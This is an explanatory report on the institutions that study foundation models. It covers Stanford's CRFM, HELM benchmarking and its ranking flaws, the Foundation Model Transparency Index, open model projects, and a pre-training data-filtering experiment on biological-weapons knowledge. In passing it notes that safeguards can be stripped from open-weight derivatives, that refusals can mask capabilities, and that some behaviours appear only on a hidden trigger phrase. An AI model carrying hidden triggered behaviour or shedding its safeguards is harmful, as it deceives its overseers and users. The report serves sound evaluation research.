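# Research centres that study foundation models: how they trace harmful capabilities, divide the testing, and are funded and governed

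## Foundation models and the bodies that study them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Thousands of products can use the same model, so a dangerous skill in the model may turn up in all of them. Over the past five years or so, university centres, non-profit evaluators, research teams inside the AI companies, government institutes and commercial testing firms have started looking for such skills.

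The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University, where Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They define it as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, and can be adapted to a wide range of further tasks. In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the data itself. Google's language model BERT, for example, learned by guessing the missing word in sentences like "I like ___ sprouts". Nobody has to label such data by hand, so the training set can be very large. People often adapt the trained model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data.

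Bommasani and colleagues summed up the importance of these models as emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that training produces behaviour nobody wrote into the system. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and it could pick up a new task from a description in plain language. OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do that, and nobody had expected it. Homogenisation means that systems are built on the same few models. By 2021, almost every leading language system was adapted from BERT or one of a few other models. Together, these raise the concern that a developer may not know everything its model can do when it is released, and that anyone who builds on the model inherits its unknown capabilities.

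### From data to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) divides the making of an AI product into six stages. The report surveys the evidence and had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. A harmful capability, something a model can do that could cause serious harm, can enter at several of these stages.

To build a foundation model, developers first gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out what they don't want. If the data contains good instructions for making a nerve agent, the model may learn them, and filtering is the developer's first chance to remove such dangerous material.

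The next stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model for weeks or months and adjust its parameters. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Abilities such as GPT-3's ability to follow a prompt arise at this stage without anyone designing them in, and harmful abilities can arise in the same way.

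Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. This can add a harmful capability unintentionally. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that runs may get better at code in general, including code for breaking into other people's computers. Developers can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, though the underlying capability may remain. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A reassuring test of the base model is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the finished model is safe.

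Most people use foundation models only as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software. The added software can make the system more or less dangerous than the model alone. Scaffolding, which lets a model plan and use tools, may turn a model that can explain a computer break-in into one that can attempt it. Filters can reduce the danger, and Bommasani and colleagues accepted that a model able to produce toxic text might be tolerable if the people building on it took enough care.

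Before release, the capability mostly stays with the developer. Some developers offer a model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send inputs and receive outputs. The developer keeps the parameters and can still cut off a user. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and alter the parameters. Others then make derivative models by fine-tuning, merging or compression, and these can keep the original's capabilities but lose its safeguards.

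Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require access to the other model's parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used reasoning outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune other models, including DeepSeek-V3. Bengio and colleagues put the reported cost of fine-tuning V3 at roughly $10,000.

These routes can chain together. OpenAI started from GPT-3 to train Codex, a model for writing code, and GitHub built its Copilot assistant on Codex. A programmer using Copilot in 2021 was thus two steps removed from OpenAI's choices about GPT-3's data. After release, developers watch how people use the product and update the model, often by more fine-tuning, and each update may change what the model can do.

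### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it "tends to do". An AI model's propensity is how readily it does something it is capable of doing. A driving examiner tests a capability when checking, in under an hour, whether someone can keep to a speed limit. An insurer who wants to know whether the same person does keep to it when driving alone has to measure a propensity, and puts a tracker in the car.

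*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical office system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one sex or age group when it hands out responsibilities. Tests on cases where sex and age don't come up would not reveal this bias.

The distinction between capability and propensity affects how to run a test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do in deployment, with real prompts and safety mechanisms in place. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a definition of capability from philosophy, under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A poor score on a dangerous task is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not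 have elicited the model's best performance.

Refusals can also hide a harmful capability, since a chatbot that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may still be able to explain it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines harmful capability as a model's capacity to increase a user's ability to cause harm, and treats refusal separately. It therefore proposes that companies report results for a version that refuses nothing as well as for the version with safeguards. Its definition is a bit narrow, since a model can also do harm that no user asked for.

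The mathematics of capabilities and propensities also differs. For a capability, test designers often model the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), which only rises with ability. Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that the curve should rise and then fall, because too much can be as bad as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that the peak is 1. Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The $30 gamble is worth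 $15 on average, against $10 and $5 for the others, so a system can choose badly by being too timid or too reckless.

They used prompts to raise and lower the positions of six families of language models on four such scales, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. The scales covered mild tendencies, namely a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. The results do not measure a model's readiness to do harm. Romero and colleagues have since extended the set to 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism and need for power. When a language model re-rated their test questions without seeing the intended answer range, it matched that range exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This exercise checked the questions and did not estimate any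 AI system's propensities.

### Why the research needed new institutions

Universities had studied AI for decades, but in 2021 Bommasani and colleagues gave reasons why existing computer science departments were not enough to study foundation models. Companies such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI were building nearly all of these models. OpenAI let a limited group of people query GPT-3 but did not release the model, and it had not released the training data for GPT-2 either. Academics could afford to train small models, but learning from a prompt had only appeared in models above a certain size, so they could not use small ones to study it. They could also probe the models that companies did release, as many did with BERT. Bommasani and colleagues thought this was useful for finding defects but might not be enough for designing models without them.

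Foundation models also had consequences well beyond computer science. Google's search engine, with four billion users, already relied partly on BERT, and people were proposing uses in medicine, law and education. Few computer scientists can say what a model's mistakes mean for a patient or a litigant. Companies have little reason to pay for work they can't profit from, and Bommasani and colleagues compared this to the drug industry's neglect of malaria.

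Stanford had an obvious interest in concluding that universities should play a large part, but the concentration it described is real and has lasted. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), draws on a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. The list is incomplete, and its criteria (state-of-the-art results, historical significance, heavy citation) probably favour big companies, but the most capable models are also the ones that people worry about most.

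High development costs explain much of this. GPT-3 reportedly cost $12 million to train (Tech Brew, *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, 2021). Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Five kinds of institution

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) opened in August 2021 with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). Its research ranges from training methods to law and economics. Universities bring together the widest range of disciplines in one institution, and their academics can spend years on a question that no client or minister has asked.

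METR is a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California. Its measurements include the length of the tasks a model can finish without help. It has no model to sell and is not part of any government, so it can compare rival developers' models on the same scale without a stake in which performs better. But it depends on those developers for access, which can range from black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs) to white-box (inspecting the parameters and internal activity).

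Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous capabilities in the company's own Claude models. An in-house team can examine a model during training, with access to the data and parameters, and can ask colleagues to change it before anyone outside the company has seen it. This arrangement is awkward because the company also wants to sell the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a leading government AI institute. A state body is far better placed than a private one to check a model's answers about weapons against classified knowledge, and it can warn ministers directly.

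Commercial firms sell evaluations of models. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such firms can work to a client's deadline and hire as demand grows, without waiting for a grant or a budget vote, but the company whose model is being tested may be paying for the evaluation.

### The quarrel over the name

CRFM held its first workshop in the month it opened, and the name "foundation model" drew immediate criticism. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the workshop that the models were "castles in the air" with no foundations whatsoever. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) objected to the suggestion that language models could be the foundation for AI research as a whole. In his view, intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and these models had no such grounding.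 He had nothing against the method of pre-training a model and fine-tuning it for another task, which his own group had used in 2014 with a large image collection.

Marcus and Davis (2021) argued in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that programmers can write a word processor because the computer underneath stores and retrieves files almost perfectly, and that GPT-3 offered no comparable reliability. They gave it a story in which a thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and is now dead. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who found that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

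Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, had a different complaint. She told Tech Brew that anyone searching for "foundation model" would not find the history of Timnit Gebru's firing. Google had fired Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models.

Percy Liang, CRFM's director, replied in the same article that a foundation is "not the entire house", and that the current ones were shaky. He and Rishi Bommasani replied at greater length that October in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They wrote that the word describes a role, since a foundation comes first, is of little use until somebody builds on it, and may be good or bad. They had avoided "foundational" because it implied fundamental principles, and they denied that these models alone were the foundation of AI.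 They considered "large language model" too narrow because models of the same kind exist for images, proteins and molecules. In response to Malik, they pointed out that models can learn from more than text, as OpenAI's CLIP did from pairs of images and captions. They conceded to Whittaker that the new name could obscure older criticism and said writers should therefore include that history, but they argued that the name also gives the criticism more weight because so much now depends on these models.

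Stanford's answer is reasonable as far as the definition goes, but Stanford had invited the misreading. Its original report also said that the word should connote stability, safety and security, and most people hear "foundation" as praise. Some of the critics' evidence is now out of date. Marcus and Davis called the models lousy at arithmetic, but by 2025 leading systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Their complaint about reliability holds up better, since in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found that leading systems made mistakes on simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture.

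The term "foundation model" has never been fully adopted. Bengio and colleagues mostly use "general-purpose AI". Stanford considered a similar label in 2021 but rejected it because it doesn't convey that the model is unfinished and that other people will build on it.

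## What Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models does

CRFM grew out of founder Percy Liang's surprise at GPT-3. He had expected to find the model's limits quickly, but was "weirded out" by how flexible it was. According to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), he first planned to build a copy of GPT-3, but the plan soon widened to testing and documenting foundation models as openly as possible. The centre still both trains its own models and measures companies' models and disclosures, mainly through a testing framework called HELM and an index of developers' transparency.

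### Origins and organisation

CRFM is part of HAI. When CRFM opened in 2021, HAI announced that computer scientists would work there alongside economists, lawyers and philosophers. CRFM still lists faculty, students, researchers and engineers from more than ten departments across the university. They study how to train models and what goes on inside them, build applications for law, music, robotics and biomedicine, examine social questions such as copyright and privacy, and advise governments. The centre's Ecosystem Graphs project maps which datasets, models and products depend on one another.

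More than 100 Stanford scholars wrote the centre's founding report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which runs to about 200 pages. Its four parts cover what the models can do, where people might apply them, how the technology works and how it affects society. Sections on misuse, security and AI safety address harmful capabilities. The report is mostly a survey and a list of research questions, with hardly any new experiments, and its warnings rest on the scholars' judgement.

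The centre also wanted to influence how companies release their models. In 2022 Liang and his colleagues Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich proposed that institutions or the wider research community should review releases. Liang thought people who buy access to a model should know what they are getting, and said "We need a nutrition label or a spec sheet". He wasn't sure whether CRFM itself would ever become an independent auditor.

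### HELM

HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, was the centre's attempt at such a label. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports HELM tests of 30 models and describes each test run by a scenario, an adaptation method and a metric. The scenario is the task and its data, such as a set of exam questions. The adaptation method is the way of getting the model to do the task, usually a prompt with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. The metric is the way of marking the answers.

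HELM gives a model several scores for the same task, whereas many earlier benchmarks gave only one, usually for accuracy. The first version had 42 scenarios, 16 of them core, and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. In an illustration from the paper, a model gives the exact right answer 57.1% of the time. That falls to 55.1% in the robustness test, which adds small disturbances such as typing errors, and to 52.4% in the fairness test, which changes things like the dialect of the question. The same model has a calibration error of 0.221, meaning its confidence differs from its actual success rate by about 22 percentage points on average. Someone choosing a model for a hospital might care more about calibration than accuracy.

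HELM gives every model the same prompts because the prompt can change the score a great deal. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google's Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Google reported a score of 90.04%, which it got by having the model write out its reasoning and using a special procedure for uncertain cases. With five worked examples and nothing more, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Google compared the higher figure with a GPT-4 score that came from the simpler method.

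Identical prompts don't make a test entirely fair, because a prompt may suit one model better than another. The software that reads the answers can also skew the scores. When the HELM team asked models to end with "The correct answer is" and a letter, some put the phrase in bold, some wrapped it in mathematical typesetting, and one added a number after the letter. The official script missed answers like these and would have marked correct ones wrong, so the team had to rewrite it.

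#### Ranking by mean win rate

Once every model has a score on every scenario, HELM needs some way to combine the scores. The first version used the mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. If there are M models and S scenarios, and model i beats n(i, s) rivals on scenario s, its mean win rate is

W(i) = (1/S) × Σₛ n(i, s) / (M − 1).

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), which examines HELM's results for 37 models, compares this ranking method to a Borda count, an election method in which candidates get points for each rival ranked below them. With this method, the scenarios don't need a common scale, and a model can't dominate the ranking just because one test produces large numbers.

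Suppose that three models take two tests.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Share of rivals beaten | Scenario 2 | Share of rivals beaten | Mean win rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.425 |

B leads A by 0.75 to 0.50. If C drops out, A and B tie at 0.50 even though neither has changed, because A beats B on scenario 1 and B beats A on scenario 2.

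Adding models can even reverse the order. If C is put back and two models are added that each score 0.795 on scenario 1 and 0.45 on scenario 2, A beats all four rivals on scenario 1 and two of them on scenario 2, for a mean win rate of 0.75. B beats one rival on scenario 1 and all four on scenario 2, for a mean win rate of 0.625. A developer could therefore raise its model's rank by entering weaker models with the right pattern of scores.

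Tiny differences also matter too much. If B had scored 0.81 instead of 0.79 on scenario 1 in the original three-model contest, its lead over A would have grown from 0.25 to 0.75, even though its mean score would have risen by only 0.01.

The centre later stopped using the mean win rate for its main ranking. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) rank models by mean score instead, citing these two weaknesses. HELM Lite, a cheaper version from December 2023, had still used the mean win rate. A later leaderboard for Arabic also reports mean scores.

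A model's mean score doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, but the tests must share a common scale. One of the five tests in HELM Capabilities marks conversations from 1 to 10, so Xu and colleagues convert those marks to a scale from 0 to 1. They then give a gain of 0.1 in conversation the same weight as a gain of 0.1 in Olympiad-level mathematics, a value judgement that affected the result in March 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first of 22 models with 0.679, mostly because of its mathematics score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 0.674, did better on general knowledge and graduate-level science.

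A gap of 0.005 is also so small that Gemini and Claude were effectively level. Each test used at most 1,000 questions, and on a rough calculation, chance differences in which questions were included would move a five-test average by about 0.007.

Two of the tests also use language models as judges. Since a judge may favour models like itself, Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies. They also replaced the official judging prompt for the mathematics test, because they found it led judges to make things up when an answer was long and wrong. Choices like these help explain why published scores differ so much. On one knowledge test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.553 in HELM, while other published figures ranged from 0.514 to 0.716.

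HELM's main leaderboards provide fairly little information about harmful capabilities. None of the five tests in HELM Capabilities is designed to measure harm, although graduate-level chemistry and biology can be misused. The centre used a separate leaderboard, AIR-Bench, for safety. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, researchers have also extended the framework to images, audio and medicine.

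Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June 2026, and the centre no longer adds features or leaderboard evaluations. The old prompts and answers remain public, and anyone can still run HELM on a new model. Reproducing the old results will get harder, however, because many came from models that companies offer only through an API and may withdraw.

Stanford researchers are still working on evaluation, and some now question the tests themselves. Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* lists a September 2026 article on Stanford research which found that benchmarks for safety, bias and reasoning often don't measure what they are supposed to. That objection applies to much of HELM, which took most of its scenarios from existing tests. Standard prompts make the scores comparable but don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

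### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

With HELM, the centre could test models it had access to without the developers' cooperation, but the tests couldn't show what data went into a model, what its training cost or who had checked it for danger before release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the centre started in October 2023 with researchers from other universities, scores companies on whether they make such information public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says the index aims to improve transparency as well as measure it.

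The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three groups. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. The 30 model indicators cover its properties, capabilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the cost of building the model, and another is whether it discloses the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluation.

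For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one flagship model. Seven filled in their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents with the help of an AI agent built on Claude. On about 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, and on about eight it missed material they had found. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people checked everything.

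Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Next they sent every company its provisional scores and gave it a week to reply. Many companies wrote back at length or asked for a meeting. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its final score was 9.7 points higher than its provisional one. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

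The replies correct mistakes and sometimes lead a company to publish something new. They also make the index partly a measure of how much effort a company puts into replying. A company with staff to spare and a willing legal department will probably score higher than one that ignores the email, even if both had published the same things beforehand.

#### Results from 2023 to 2025

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in May 2024 and then fell to 41 in December 2025. The best score rose from 54 to 85 to 95. IBM scored the 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Six companies have been in all three editions.

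| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

In 2025, most companies disclosed little about how they build their models. IBM scored all 34 points in this "upstream" category, while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral scored none. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored at most three each. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the cost of building their models, about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised test material.

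Wan and colleagues say companies are secretive partly because copyright lawsuits make it risky to list training data, and partly because they see their computing arrangements as a competitive advantage. Google told the team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and might create security risks. But IBM and Writer disclosed such figures, so the other companies had at least some choice. Writer and AI21 Labs also did well overall. Like IBM, they sell mainly to other businesses, which have more reason to ask difficult questions about data and risk than someone using a chatbot at home.

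#### How far the years can be compared

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse, and they are probably right. But the fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline, because the questions, the companies and the way of collecting answers also changed.

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new ones, kept nine unchanged and derived the other 36 from old ones by rewording, splitting or merging them. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Some became easier to meet, since a company need only name its five largest data sources of each kind and can earn certain points by explaining that another firm holds the information. Nobody knows what a company's 2024 disclosures would have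 scored under the 2025 rules.

The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney joined in 2025, and all four scored below average. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points compared with the 17-point fall in the overall average. Seven of the nine scored lower, which supports the claim of a decline, but gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer offset much of their losses.

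Scores also depend on how the team collects information. In 2023 the team gathered public information about every company, but in 2024 every company submitted its own report, which could include unpublished facts. Companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of that year's improvement. In 2025 about half the companies didn't submit a report, and their average score was roughly half that of the companies that did. They may be more secretive anyway, but the team also couldn't find facts they hadn't published. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 after it stopped submitting a report, though it had also switched its flagship from an open-weight model to a closed one.

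The most convincing evidence of decline is that companies have stopped disclosing specific facts they used to give. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had given as 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Meta described the behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but it published no equivalent description for Llama 4 and no technical report. These comparisons involve different models, but they don't depend on averages or on a new definition.

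#### Disclosure and safety

The index can't show whether models with higher scores are safer. Testing that would require comparing the scores with an independent measure of harm for the same models, which the index doesn't include. Its own breakdown shows that the total score is a poor guide even to what companies disclose about safety.

Ten of the indicators deal directly with risks and the measures a developer takes against them. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned seven of these ten points, and Writer earned four. Yet Writer's total was 72, against 46 for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. Writer did well because it was open about things like computing power and customers, which is useful information but doesn't show whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

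A good score on those ten indicators wouldn't show that a model was safe. The team awards a point for publishing a risk evaluation before or at release, whatever the result. IBM published scores for one of its Granite models on a set of harmful prompts, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception (higher is better), but it would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2. IBM's models may also be less dangerous than OpenAI's simply because they are less capable, and the index doesn't account for that.

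One indicator may reward a practice that makes the world less safe. A developer gets a point for releasing its model's weights (the main part of its parameters). This helps outside researchers a lot, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the release can't be recalled. Experts dispute whether openness makes the world safer overall, and a transparency score can't resolve that.

Another problem with using disclosure as a target is that a company can learn how to answer the questionnaire, so a good score might come from better paperwork as much as from better practice. Almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the examples that the team had sent out. This makes them easier to compare, and IBM also disclosed things that no other company did.

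Disclosure still matters for safety, because the public needs it to check companies' safety claims, and most of the 13 companies disclosed too little for that. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk. Only IBM gave enough detail for others to repeat its risk evaluation.

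The index may have made companies slightly more open about security. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft, and found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. By 2025, eight of the index's 13 companies had disclosed their security measures, some of them through the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wan and colleagues call transparency an "instrumental good", worth having for what people can do with it, which is a better description than "safety score".

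### Building models as a research method

When a developer won't disclose how it made a model, researchers can try to make a similar one themselves. They then know what went into it and can change one ingredient to see what happens.

#### Alpaca

Stanford's best-known early model was Alpaca, which Rohan Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues released in March 2023. Researchers could already use models that followed instructions well, such as ChatGPT, but couldn't examine their internals. Taori's team fine-tuned the smallest version of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had made available to researchers, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the examples, starting from 175 that people had written. The whole process, a form of distillation, cost less than $600.

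The team compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The test was small, covered mainly everyday tasks like writing emails, and was judged by Alpaca's own makers. Still, it showed that the manner of a much more expensive model could be imitated cheaply. Alpaca also made things up. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma had replaced decades before.

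The team put a public demonstration online and took it down about a week later, citing the cost of running it and the weakness of its content filters. This ended public access to Stanford's own copy, but the training examples and code stayed online and LLaMA's weights had already leaked, so anyone with a few hundred dollars could still make another Alpaca, with or without filters. This was awkward for a university studying harmful capabilities, because the materials that let other scientists check the work also let other people repeat it for their own purposes.

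#### Marin

Alpaca's makers published their training recipe after they had finished the model. With Marin, a project that started in 2024, Stanford researchers began publishing experiments while they were still running. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes the project as an "open lab". David Hall leads its engineering, and Srikanth Kilaru manages products at Google, whose JAX software the team used to train the model.

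Marin shares much more than downloadable weights, which are enough for many developers to call a model "open". According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on a different effort to build open AI, the Marin team shares its discussions, code and weights, the sources of all the training data, and the results of both failed and successful experiments. Marin records every experiment as an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub, and visitors can look at the training runs on another site. The team also invites outsiders to propose and run experiments.

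This helps researchers trace where a harmful capability came from, which is hard to do by probing a finished model. Suppose a model can give sound advice on making a toxin. The ability might come from a few documents in the pre-training data, from general knowledge of chemistry or from something in post-training. Researchers can only guess with a closed model and with most open-weight ones, but with Marin they can look up the data and, given enough computing power, retrain the model without the suspect part.

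The failed experiments also help readers tell a reliable method from a lucky one. A report on a finished model usually describes the choices that worked, but not how many others the developer tried. If an experiment is on the record while it's still running, the developer can't quietly leave it out when the result is disappointing.

The method can't be used to study abilities that emerge only in the largest models, because Marin's models are too small to have them. The first has 8 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 12.7 trillion tokens, according to *marin-community/marin-8b-base* (2025), a listing by Featherless, a company that hosts the model. A later one has 32 billion parameters. Both are much smaller than GPT-3, though they were trained on far more data. Findings are also hard to check, because few outsiders could afford to repeat a full training run.

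Open Athena, a non-profit with operations in the United States and Britain, now does most of the development of Marin, with contributions from volunteers. According to a July 2026 notice from ARC, University College London's research computing centre, Open Athena supplies university laboratories with engineers, computing power and coordination, and its biggest project is its partnership with Liang's group on Marin. Liang still directs CRFM, but on his web page he asks people who want to do research with him to join the Marin community. Volunteers now run HELM, and building models has become a more active part of the work he began in 2021 than evaluating them.

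The trade-off that Alpaca exposed is more serious for Marin because of the project's ambition. Liang (2026) presented it as the "open development of frontier AI" in *Marin*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in April. Today's Marin models are too small to add much to what a malicious person could download elsewhere. But if the project reaches the frontier, that person could have a leading model, its data and code, and a record of which training changes worked.

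## Finding where harmful capabilities come from

Researchers can get the best evidence of where a harmful capability comes from by retraining the model without the suspected source, as Marin allows, and comparing the result with the original model.

### Training with and without a suspected cause

Researchers pick a suspected cause, such as a set of documents about dangerous viruses. They train one model with the documents and another without them, keeping the models' size and design, the amount of data and the training settings the same. Then they give both models the same test. If the model trained with the documents scores higher, the documents are probably the reason.

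The other possible reason is luck. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order in which it sees the training data. Two models that differ only in their seed can score differently, so careful researchers train several models with the suspected cause and several without it. The estimated effect is the average score with the cause minus the average without it, and it should be large compared with the spread within each group. If three models trained alike score 38, 41 and 44, a fall of two points after removing the documents is very weak evidence that the documents matter.

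Studying a finished model can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't show how the same model would have turned out on different data. Another company's model is a poor substitute, since it will differ in size, data, post-training and much else. Some behaviours appear only when the input contains a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably never see them.

To remove something from the pre-training data, researchers have to pre-train the model again, and few university groups can pay for that at a useful size. Fine-tuning costs far less, and OpenAI sells it for some of its closed models. Small academic teams have therefore done a lot of the work on fine-tuning, while large pre-training experiments tend to need a company, a government or donated chips.

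### Taking dangerous biology out of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on knowledge related to biological weapons. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model. They used unfiltered data for one model and data filtered to remove risky biology for the others.

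The simpler filter removed every pre-training document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, 8.42% of the total. The other filter ran a small classifier on those documents and kept the ones classified as harmless. Even the filter with the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on background knowledge that someone planning a biological attack might need. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

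| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Biology, multiple choice (%) | Biology, answers rated separately (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

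All four filtered models lost at least six points on the first biology test, and on the second they fell to about the level of guessing. Their general scores hardly changed or rose slightly. Chance in which questions were included would move each biology score by roughly 1.5 points, which is too little to explain the falls. O'Brien and colleagues report one model for each setting and no repeats with other seeds. This is a weakness, although the four filtered models scored so similarly that they are nearly as good as repeats. There are no similar models to check the unfiltered model's scores against.

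The filter was also crude. Its word list removed about one document in twelve, many of them harmless, so the experiment links the knowledge to a broad class of documents but doesn't identify which ones it came from.

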